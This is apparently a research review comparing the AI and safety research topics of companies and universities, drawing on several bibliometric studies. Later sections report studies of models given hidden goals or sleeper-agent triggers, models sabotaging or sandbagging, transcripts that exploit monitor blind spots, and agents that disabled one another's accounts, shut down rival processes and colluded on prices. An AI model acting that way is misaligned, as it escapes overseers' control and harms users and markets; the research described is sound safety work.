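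The model's 61 per cent accuracy could still reflect a sizeable difference in topics. Suppose the model looked only at whether an abstract was about deep learning, and labelled every such paper joint and every other paper not joint. If 60 per cent of joint papers and 38 per cent of the others were about deep learning, it would be right 61 per cent of the time. Most people who study research agendas would be interested in that difference of 22 percentage points. Classifying single papers is a hard test because topics overlap, and groups can differ a lot on average even when most individual papers could have come from either.

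The samples also differ. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each took part in more than 500 of the joint AAAI and IJCAI papers, and eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese. Houssard's sample contains only papers with public code. Each study's findings may therefore be correct for its own sample.

Some evidence links company funding to more insular citation. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch (2025) studied about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 1998 to 2022. Industry-funded papers were more likely than unfunded ones to cite other industry-funded work and recent work. Liang and colleagues found a similar "industry bubble" among industry teams, while academic teams cited industry and academic work more evenly. Being cited mostly by similar researchers could keep a group's topics narrow, but the pattern could also just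 reflect company researchers working on the same few problems.

### Deep learning, companies or both

Companies took on a larger role in AI research just as deep learning, the method behind today's large models, came to dominate the field. Researchers may therefore have concentrated on the same topics because companies led them there, or because deep learning worked and they would have adopted it anyway.

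Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, have the best evidence on which came first. In 2012 a deep-learning system trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a margin that surprised the field. They treated this as a shock that companies had not planned. Using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, they estimated what the AI conferences would have looked like without deep learning, based on the non-AI conferences, which it had barely affected. Large technology companies published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than the estimate, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

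So deep learning's success probably helped draw companies into AI research. But the comparison would overstate the effect if researchers moved from other areas of computer science into AI after 2012, because the non-AI conferences would then have lost papers to deep learning too. Ahmed and Wahed also measured who published, not how varied the topics were. They trace part of the divide to computing power, because large companies published more on deep learning than universities of either kind. This fits the unequal-access explanation.

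Companies were also too small a part of the field to have changed its average much through their own papers. They account for less than 20 per cent of participation in the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues counted. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90 per cent of company papers and 50 per cent of other papers use deep learning. If companies' share of papers doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, deep learning's share of the whole field rises only from 54 to 58 per cent. It would reach 82 per cent only if deep learning's share of the other papers also rose from 50 to 80 per cent.

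Companies may have contributed to this narrowing. Papers with a company author got about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and number of institutions. Researchers who follow the most cited work would then drift towards the topics companies study. But citations are weak evidence of influence over topics, since a medical researcher studying tumours might cite a Google paper only because they used Google's software.

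The timing does not fit a simple explanation based on company growth either. Companies' share of AI research almost doubled over the 2010s, but the variety of topics rose for the first half of that period. Klinger and colleagues link the rise to researchers trying deep learning in new areas. Variety may have levelled off after 2017 because researchers had run out of new areas, or because companies and leading universities had converged on the same problems, but the data cannot show which. On balance, the success of deep learning seems to explain the direction of the field as a whole better than company growth does. Separately, company research was less varied within the same years, which could be the result of sorting, direction or access. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to learn whether the employer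 causes the change.

None of these studies identifies safety research separately, so they offer only indirect evidence about it. The nearest topics in Klinger and colleagues' data are adversarial attacks, where companies published more than their share, and law and ethics, where academics did. This resembles a split between experiments inside companies and governance research outside, but only loosely, because adversarial attacks then mostly meant fooling image classifiers, and many papers on law and ethics have nothing to do with the risks that safety researchers study. Governance research also often appears as policy reports, most of which are not on arXiv.

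The overall variety of a company's research is also a poor guide to the variety of its safety team's work. Google could look narrow because it writes hundreds of papers on vision and language, even if its safety staff divide their work evenly between theory and experiments. The data also mostly cover companies that aren't frontier developers. The 15 most active include IBM, Bosch, Siemens and Intel, and the data end before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

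## Company and university safety papers compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of safety papers by employer. The researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers belong to a project at the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, and present their results as support for their proposal that companies give outsiders more data on how released models behave.

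### Choosing and sorting the papers

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. Strauss and colleagues searched it for papers with an author at one of the eleven institutions and a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing a collection from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). They counted nearly everything on the two websites as research on generative AI, leaving out product promotions, posts that duplicated a paper, and system cards, the reports that companies release with new models.

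They then looked for safety papers in two steps. A search for 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust", kept about half of the collection. An OpenAI language model then read the titles and abstracts and rejected most of what remained. It put each of the 1,178 surviving papers into exactly one of eight categories:

- alignment, which means making models behave as people intend
- testing and evaluation
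- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- ethics and bias
- policy and governance
- risks after release, such as addictive or manipulative products
- the safety of AI agents, which act on their own or with one another

The definitions are broad. Testing includes ordinary performance benchmarks, and alignment includes making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions can count as safety research. The headcounts involved the same judgement call, because the companies' post-training teams could count as safety staff or as product developers. The broad definitions probably raise the companies' numbers here, because companies sell helpful, well-tested models.

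Strauss and colleagues' data can't show whether companies neglect theory. The data have no category for theory, and the sample would miss most mathematical papers on idealised agents because their abstracts would rarely mention language models.

The researchers report no check of the model's labels against human judgement, and they name three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that sorted the papers. Errors may be more common in company papers than in university papers, or the reverse, which could distort the comparison. For example, companies often describe work on biased answers as alignment, and a model that reads only the abstract may follow their wording.

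Finally, they used fractional counting but kept only the shares of the eleven institutions, so a nonprofit's share of a joint paper is not counted. This reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693, of which 438 belong to the universities and 255 to the companies. Papers written only by nonprofit researchers are not in the sample. The comparison therefore leaves out independent researchers, who may make up the largest group in the field.

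### What the two groups publish

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Of these, on safety and reliability | 438 (12.2%) | 255 (16.7%) |
| Citations of all papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Safety makes up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. In Strauss and colleagues' tables, the row for "all" generative AI papers leaves out the safety papers, so dividing by it would overstate the shares, giving 20 per cent for companies and 14 per cent for universities. The companies' share is also larger without fractional counting, at 15.1 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent, so the result does not depend on the attribution rule. It may still depend on the broad definition of safety.

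The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both grew quickly. They gave low priority to policy and governance and to risks after release throughout. Ethics and bias is much more prominent at the universities. These patterns fit the suspicion that company researchers run experiments on models while people elsewhere study the effects on society.

Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. Their data are too thin to support "only". The charts print no number for a category with fewer than ten papers, and 255 company papers spread over five companies and eight categories average about six per category at each company. Even if each company divided its papers evenly among the categories, most of the results would have no number in the charts.

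The companies also account for very unequal numbers of papers. Google produced 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63 per cent, and Microsoft produced another 369. Anthropic and OpenAI together produced 126, or 8 per cent, although people in the field would probably most like to know about those two. The Google figure covers all of Google, not just Google DeepMind. An average across the companies therefore mostly describes Google, and Anthropic's safety staff could have quite different priorities without changing it much.

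The count of 64 Meta papers is probably too low because the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website. They acknowledge that their sample therefore likely understates the companies' influence.

Company papers get far more citations than university papers, but the advantage varies by company. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations, while Microsoft's average 32, close to the University of Washington's 30. After controlling for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about a 9 per cent chance of being among the most cited 1 per cent, compared with at most about 2 per cent for a university paper.

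A single paper can change these citation totals a great deal. The sample is missing OpenAI's best-known paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations and would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000. Citations are therefore a poor measure of how many people work on a topic, though they may indicate which topics other researchers notice. By number of papers, the companies no longer lead the universities, except that Google still publishes more safety papers than any one university. The emphasis on alignment and testing remains, and Google's work on privacy and security becomes more visible.

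The choice of universities probably makes the gap between the sectors look smaller than it is. Four of the six (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford) are among the universities that publish the most AI papers with companies, and Klinger and colleagues found that their research was unusually narrow for their size. Academics at smaller universities may differ more from company researchers than the academics in this sample do.

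### The neglected areas as shares of output

Strauss and colleagues' most prominent claim is that companies severely neglect the problems that appear once people use a model. To measure this, they searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, for words linked to eight areas. For example, "hospital" or "clinician" marked a paper as medical, and "sycophancy" (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) or "persuasion" marked it as behavioural.

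The raw counts make companies look worst almost everywhere, because the universities wrote 2.3 times as many papers. Dividing each count by the group's total output gives a fairer comparison:

| Area | Universities (of 3,578 papers) | Companies (of 1,527 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
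| Behavioural risks | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies devote a clearly smaller share of their papers to medical uses and misinformation than universities do, and a somewhat smaller share to finance. Their share on accuracy is twice as large, and the two groups are about level in the other four areas. In a rough check that treats the fractional counts as whole papers, the gaps for medical uses, misinformation and accuracy are more than twice their standard errors. The other gaps could be due to chance.

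Strauss and colleagues estimate that the eight areas together make up about 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers. Medical uses, misinformation and finance account for the whole difference. The other five areas together make up a slightly larger share of company papers (2.9 per cent) than of university papers (2.2 per cent).

The three areas where companies lag are weak evidence about safety research, because most of the papers in them are not about safety. Only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers passed the safety test, compared with 55 per cent of the accuracy papers. A typical medical paper might use a language model to summarise hospital records. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have large medical schools, so they would write more such papers whatever the companies' attitude to risk.

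Strauss and colleagues give those safety percentages for both groups combined. If the same percentages held within each group, about 32 company papers and 82 university papers would be about both safety and one of the eight areas. That is 2.1 per cent of the companies' output and 2.3 per cent of the universities', but 12 per cent of the companies' safety papers and 19 per cent of the universities'. Companies therefore publish more safety research relative to their total output, and a smaller share of it deals with these areas. The estimate would change if company papers on hallucination, for example, were more often about safety than university papers on the same topic.

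The AI Disclosures Project has also made a claim about the results that the data do not support. In its post summarising the study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), Ilan Strauss wrote that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that come before release. That figure is the share of all company papers that mention none of the eight areas. Five out of six company papers are not about safety, so most of the 96 per cent are on other subjects, such as building better models.

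Strauss and colleagues treat testing as mainly pre-release work. As another check, they asked two AI models which of the testing papers dealt substantively with released systems, for example by studying real users. The models put the share at between 15 and 35 per cent, though they left many papers unclassified, and the split was roughly the same for company and university papers.

None of the behavioural papers from either sector dealt with addiction to AI products or with people forming relationships with them, which is strong evidence that both sectors neglect these topics. The reasons may differ, since universities lack data on how people use commercial models, while companies have the data but may prefer not to publish what they learn. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and then withdrew it. The company's account, which the Disclosures Project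 quotes, mentioned existing research on "mirroring and emotional reliance" that had not yet become part of its checks before release. At least one company was therefore studying behavioural risks at a time when the count included almost no company papers about them. If companies publish a smaller share of this research than universities do, the difference in papers overstates the difference in research.

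### Profit, beliefs and what they would predict

Strauss and colleagues explain the companies' priorities partly by commercial incentives, since a company gains from research that makes its products work better and may lose from research that exposes harm its products have done. Their other explanation is a philosophy, influential in several companies, that treats unlikely but catastrophic outcomes from very capable AI as the most important risk. Someone who holds it will worry more about a model that deceives its developers than about one that gives a poor answer on a mortgage application. For example, the researchers say OpenAI's early work on the social effects of releasing language models gave way to work on existential risk and profitable products.

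They did not test either explanation. Their data include no measure of commercial pressure or researchers' beliefs, and they did not track researchers who changed employers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) use the same sample in the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, and state the explanation alongside the results in the abstract, writing that attention to bias waned "as commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the same pattern as evidence that the profit motive skews research. Neither publication adds a second measurement, so the finding still rests on one collection of papers.

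Commercial pressure and beliefs about catastrophe have different implications for whether employers change what people study. Commercial pressure would act mostly through managers, who would steer researchers towards useful work. Beliefs about catastrophe would act mostly through sorting, since people who hold them would seek out companies where they can work on advanced models, and would probably have studied alignment anyway. Both lead to a company with many alignment papers. Strauss and colleagues add that the philosophy behind these beliefs has also reached universities, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford, which would narrow the gap between the sectors.

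The commercial explanation fits the recomputed shares only in part. False answers put customers off, and companies do devote a larger share of their papers to accuracy than universities do. But AI companies also want to sell to hospitals and banks, and they devote a smaller share of their papers to medicine and finance. Unequal access could explain the medical gap better, because academics in medical schools can work with clinicians and patient records more easily than company staff can.

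The Disclosures Project quotes Nathan Lambert's view that OpenAI's flattering model was an honest technical mistake and that the company's culture favours useful answers over keeping people engaged. The project disagrees, arguing that competition led OpenAI to release the update despite mixed test results. Even if the project is right, its argument is about a product release and does not show that competition also determines what OpenAI's safety researchers study.

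### Responsible AI at a wider range of companies

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) covers many more companies than the first comparison, but it looks at "responsible AI", meaning research on the ethical and social implications of AI. It draws on 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 companies that held an American AI patent, and about 5.3 million by 100 leading universities. Nur Ahmed, the lead author, also co-wrote the *Science* article on industry's growing influence.

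The researchers trained a classifier on papers from three responsible AI conferences and on other AI and non-AI papers. It weighted the abstract at 70 per cent and the title and the name of the journal or conference at 30 per cent. They checked 500 randomly chosen papers by hand and found that 92.4 per cent of its labels were correct. A keyword search and a separate language model produced the same overall pattern. This classification is therefore better tested than the one Strauss and colleagues used.

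Of the 519 companies with any AI papers, 34.5 per cent had published at least one on responsible AI. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Ahmed and colleagues reported that nearly 90 per cent of the patent-holding companies did no such research, and they called this lack of engagement "concerning". The two figures are consistent, because the 34.5 per cent is about 179 companies, only 10 per cent of all 1,771. The revision of January 2026 uses the smaller group and describes the companies as varied. The smaller group seems the better choice, since a company that publishes no AI research is not neglecting responsible AI in particular.

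The 100 leading companies published fewer responsible-AI papers relative to their other AI papers than the 100 universities did. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities. Google and Microsoft supply 88 per cent of the company papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, so the low average across companies is a poor guide to the companies that dominate the comparison of safety papers.

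From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with an industry author stayed between 20 and 23 per cent at three conferences devoted to responsible AI, while it rose from 29 to 37 per cent at ten conventional AI conferences. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar result when they divided credit for each paper among its authors. Industry authors were more common on influential papers at the three responsible AI conferences, appearing on 25 of the 50 most cited, though only six of the 50 came from industry alone.

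The researchers compared the topics of 391 papers with only company authors and 10,408 with only university authors. Software grouped the abstracts into ten themes based on their vocabulary. Company papers concentrated on bias, algorithmic fairness, explainable AI (making a model's decisions understandable) and how people interact with AI. University papers also covered bias but gave more attention to moral questions, accountability and effects on society. Both groups studied privacy. The team repeated the analysis with 400 randomly chosen university papers, about the same number as the company papers, and got consistent results.

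Company and university researchers covered largely similar themes in papers from conventional AI conferences, which were grouped in the same way. The difference was therefore specific to responsible AI, where some questions concern the companies themselves. Research on whether a model should be built rarely helps a company sell it, whereas research on explaining the model's decisions can.

The two comparisons disagree about bias. Ahmed and colleagues found it among the companies' main themes up to 2022, while Strauss and colleagues found little company work on ethics and bias in generative AI. Companies may have dropped the topic, and Ahmed and colleagues cite reports that several technology companies cut their responsible-AI teams. If those cuts explain the difference, employers would have changed the mix of topics by choosing which staff to keep, even if no individual researcher switched.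 But the disagreement may also come from differences in the samples. Only one includes IBM, which released a widely known set of tools for measuring fairness. Much research on bias also concerns systems that score or classify people, which a search for papers on language models would mostly miss.

Unlike Strauss and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues also tried to measure commercial value, by matching company papers to the American patents that cite them. Between 2010 and 2022, patents cited 88 responsible-AI papers with a company author and 7,532 company papers on other AI topics. This is consistent with companies doing less of the kind of research that leads to fewer inventions. It is weak evidence about their motives, though, because a new way of thinking about fairness may be useful to a company without being patentable, and companies also apply such research through internal rules and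 free tools.

These results apply only loosely to frontier developers. The data end in 2022 and cover only peer-reviewed papers, while Anthropic and OpenAI often publish on their own websites. In the 2026 revision, Ahmed and colleagues praise Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, as an example of responsible-AI research, but their count would miss it because Anthropic released it without peer review. The classifier also learned to identify responsible AI from work presented at ethics and fairness conferences, so it might miss a paper on deceptive models.

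### Changes across the whole field

Companies may have moved away from bias because AI research as a whole did. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort each of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into one class, such as ethics, safety or general machine learning. Safety, meaning work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics.

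Silva and Oduro did not separate papers by employer, so the share of this growth that came from companies is unknown. But the trend makes a decline in companies' attention to bias harder to interpret, because if attention to ethics fell as much at universities, the decline would not be evidence that employment affects what researchers study. Strauss and colleagues plot each category by year for both groups but do not compare the changes.

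The differences between company and university papers also resemble those between papers from the safety and ethics research communities. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, and that only 11 per cent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Companies may publish more experiments and less on social effects mainly because they hire from the safety community.

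AI safety and ethics researchers seem to collaborate mostly within their own communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed co-authorship of 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, a share too high for chance to explain. The separation is less complete than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had a record that mixed safety and ethics terms. A researcher's community could still be a better guide to their topic than their employer is. Adding employers to Roytburg and Miller's data would allow a test of this, by comparing company and university researchers in the same community.

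## What the companies' own safety papers cover

The comparisons with universities count both making a chatbot follow instructions and studying models that deceive their developers as "alignment", so it is hard to tell from them which safety problems company staff work on. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams used narrower categories in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which they corrected in September 2024. They also forecast which categories the companies would take up next. The companies have since published two more years of research, enough to roughly check those forecasts.

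### Eighty papers in eleven categories

Delaney and colleagues looked for technical research that makes large-scale harm from AI misuse or accidents less likely. They included papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI published on their websites between January 2022 and July 2024. They also included papers that had one of a set of safety terms in the title and a first author who listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. They read the titles and abstracts of the 80 papers they found and put each paper in the category that fitted best.

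| Category | What the research does | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Trains models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 (39%) | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translates a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 (24%) | No large fall |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | No large fall |
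| Safety evaluations | Tests models for dangerous abilities | 9 (11%) | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measures and reduces attempts by models to gain resources or influence | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Gets models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Looks for kinds of AI that are safe for reasons one can prove or explain | 2 (3%) | Little interest |
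| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge or skills from a model | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately gives a model a fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | 1 (1%) | Little interest |
| Multi-agent safety | Studies risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | Little interest |
| Control | Limits the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm | 0 | Some growth |

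Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. The human feedback papers range from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, to debate between AI systems, which no company had put into a product.

The zeros partly reflect the search method. DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well groups of agents cooperate, but the study's rules excluded it, in part because its title contained none of the search terms. Under the forum post presenting the study by the institute IAPS, a reader familiar with DeepMind's interpretability work said that the data missed about half of that work. Delaney and colleagues declined to add the missing papers because adding them for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. The true share for interpretability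 is therefore probably above 24 per cent, unless the search missed papers in the other categories at the same rate.

The first-author rule also leaves out research that company staff shape without leading. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the main group at Google DeepMind working on existential risk from AI advised more than 70 pieces of outside work over two years. A study that classifies work by first author would probably count most of these as academic or independent research.

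### What a company gains from each kind of research

The forecast came from a judgement about three incentives. Research can improve a company's reputation with customers, recruits and the public, help it comply with regulation or influence it, and make its products more useful.

All three incentives favor research on human feedback, because the training makes a chatbot less likely to offend people, less likely to produce illegal text, and much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues thought all three were weak or negative for model organisms. News that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model might alarm people. The results might encourage regulation, and if the company's products later caused harm, a court might find it negligent because it had known about the danger. The models in these experiments are also simpler than the best ones, so developers learn little from them about improving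 a product.

If agents from several companies together cause a market crash, it may be impossible to tell which developer is to blame, so no single company has much reason to work on this kind of multi-agent safety. Safety by design is a long-term and uncertain project, and a provably safe system might be less capable than its competitors, at least at first.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of the analysis because they could not tell which topics concern about AI risk would favor. They also thought that companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. Their method therefore tests only one explanation, commercial self-interest. Even if that explanation is correct, it does not distinguish sorting from direction, since a company could follow its incentives through either.

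### Model organisms

The forecast was most clearly wrong here, mostly because of Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists 56 entries from January 2025 to July 2026, two of which are announcements about teams and fellowships. At least seven of the other 54 focus on models that researchers deliberately trained to have a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic's staff gave a model a secret goal and used it to test methods of finding such goals. A year later they released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

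Seven of 54 entries is 13 per cent, against 1 per cent in the baseline, but the blog is written by one company's alignment staff and the baseline covers three companies. Two of the blog's 15 entries from the baseline period, also 13 per cent, concern "sleeper agents", models trained to act maliciously when a trigger appears. So Anthropic was already interested in this work, and its share stayed the same as the blog grew. Delaney and colleagues knew that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the method and added that the company might continue it despite the usual incentives.

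Elsewhere the forecast looks better. Shah and Farquhar's account of Google DeepMind's work describes no project built mainly on deliberately faulty models.

With hindsight, the research has an obvious use for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because a model with a known fault is a good way to test the checks made before release. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a test of whether its own checks would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. But the incentive account can explain this research only by adding a benefit that the original analysis missed. If analysts can always find such a benefit afterwards, the account can explain any topic a company takes up and predicts very little.

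### Multi-agent safety

Companies now publish a little on multi-agent systems. An April 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Anthropic also published a larger piece, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

In one experiment, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested quickly treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. Over 120 runs per model, 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel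 agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without the channel still matched prices by using the public listings.

The same publication reports that 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. The shared group used about four times as much text and searched more widely, and the two methods were about equally efficient on the code they both covered. This part of the work aims to get more out of a team of agents, which helps sell them. Delaney and colleagues had expected the topic to become more relevant once companies sold agents that act on their own, so the growth fits the usefulness incentive quite well.

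Google DeepMind is paying outside researchers to do some of the research. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million, offered jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research funder ARIA, with support from Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that market forces will deal with some of these problems but that others will "fall through the gaps". Delaney and colleagues had expected slow progress without outside money for much the same reason, but they had not suggested that a frontier developer would provide some of it.

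### Safety by design, and the categories expected to grow

The forecast about safety by design has been correct so far. None of the 54 entries on Anthropic's blog proposes a kind of AI that would be safe because of how it is built, and the closest work at Google DeepMind is some mathematics on the nature of agents.

No papers in the baseline were about control, but it later became a regular topic at all three companies. Anthropic published a benchmark of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitoring systems, and a method for testing safeguards against models that might deliberately do poor safety research. Google DeepMind published a roadmap for control and built monitors into the agents that its staff use. OpenAI's newest publications, as listed on 1 December 2026, included an account of how it monitors for misaligned models and unauthorised actions by agents.

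The forecast was right about control, although the incentives gave little reason to predict it. According to the analysis, control research had limited publicity value, no regulation required it, and it would not make products more useful except by letting companies deploy models they could not fully trust. A reader of the forum post asked why, given this, control was not on the list of neglected topics. Control's usefulness for deployment turned out to be important, because companies began giving agents access to their own code and systems.

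Honesty research grew mainly through work on models' written reasoning. Anthropic tested whether models accurately describe how they reached an answer and found that they often do not. Google DeepMind's team argued that the reasoning is still worth monitoring on hard tasks. Research on power-seeking grew through tests for sabotage and self-preservation. Shah and Farquhar describe one case in which apparent self-preservation turned out to come from ambiguous instructions. On unlearning, three posts on Anthropic's blog cover keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model or confining it to parts that developers can remove or switch off.

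The forecast was fairly accurate, but the reasoning behind it held up less well. The three companies face similar customers, regulators and competitors, so these incentives should push them towards the same topics. But Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers in the baseline and has published most of the visible work on model organisms, while the mathematical work on agents is at Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues themselves suggested that the interpretability papers might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than general incentives. These differences suggest that a company's topics depend on who founded and joined it, which is closer to sorting, although early researchers could also set the topics for people who arrive later.

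### Economic and governance research inside the companies

The baseline cannot show whether companies neglect governance, because Delaney and colleagues left it out, along with research on systems already released. The companies' own pages show a good deal of work on the economy and society, at least at Anthropic. By November 2026, Anthropic listed these numbers of posts by team:

| Team | Posts |
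|---|---|
| Alignment | 51 |
| Frontier Red Team (tests of dangerous capabilities) | 38 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Engineering | 28 |
| Economics | 26 |
| Societal Impacts | 25 |
| Science | 18 |

Economics and Societal Impacts together have as many posts as Alignment and make up 23 per cent of the 221. The comparison somewhat understates the alignment team's output, since the team also has its own blog and some of its entries may appear only there. Post counts are also a rough measure because posts range from long papers to short updates. Still, the list shows that the company's researchers study AI's effects on society.

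Much of this work uses information that outsiders lack. The Economic Index reports draw on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page lists a paper with a new measure of AI's effects on the labour market, and Anthropic co-wrote a review of worker retraining programmes with the independent researcher David Roodman. Of the ten newest publications on Anthropic's *Research* page in July 2026, three were about the economy or how people use Claude, and none was about law or regulation.

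AI companies may start to publish more research on governance. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) set out the research questions of the Anthropic Institute, a new group inside the company. Several are about governance. One is what kind of hotline governments and companies would need in an AI crisis, on the model of the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow. Others are who should be able to slow down AI research if it began to accelerate itself, and how existing law could apply to agents that act without supervision. The agenda does not include whether developers should need a licence or pay for damage their models cause, where the company's own interests are most directly at stake. It is also a list of intentions, so it gives little indication of how much governance research the Institute will publish.

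For its economic work, Anthropic recruited Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how advanced AI could change economic activity. It also recruited Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Hitzig already worked on the topic, so her recruitment looks like sorting.

Twelve companies have also published policies on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do about them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Shah and Farquhar's group did much of the early work on Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which many teams across Google now work on. Shah and Farquhar say that Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment, and a later version added harmful manipulation as a risk.

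This is governance work on company policies, and counts of papers mostly miss it. It differs from outsiders' governance research because a company's own policy binds it only as far as the company chooses. Staff sometimes argue for outside constraints, as Jakub Pachocki did on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* when he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. But the companies' research pages contain far more about measuring AI's effects than about laws that would restrict its developers. The suspicion that company staff do little governance research is fair for research on such laws but wrong for research on AI's economic and social effects.

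### Theory inside the companies

Few papers in the baseline were theoretical. Delaney and colleagues placed agent foundations under safety by design, a category with two papers. One of them, DeepMind's *Discovering Agents*, tries to define mathematically what makes a system an agent. Some theoretical work on debate may be counted under human feedback, so the baseline may include more than two theory papers.

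Google DeepMind has since published more theoretical work. Besides *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Shah and Farquhar list a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. They also list a mathematical measure of whether new kinds of AI model would still need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. On Anthropic's alignment blog, two or three of the 54 entries are mainly conceptual, such as an essay on why AI assistants might behave like human characters, and none appears to be mathematical theory.

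Theory may make up a smaller share of Google DeepMind's safety research than its publications suggest. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's effort on debate and related oversight methods goes into experiments it has not published, so outsiders mainly see the theory.

According to their summary, the team has also changed how it chooses projects. It used to favour more conceptual approaches that might work for far more capable systems, and it avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main model. It now chooses projects that should help with both current and future systems, and works with the Gemini teams to put the results into the product. The interpretability researchers made a similar change. They had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. After mostly negative results on practical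 tasks, they turned to other methods, including simple detectors that now help prevent misuse of Gemini.

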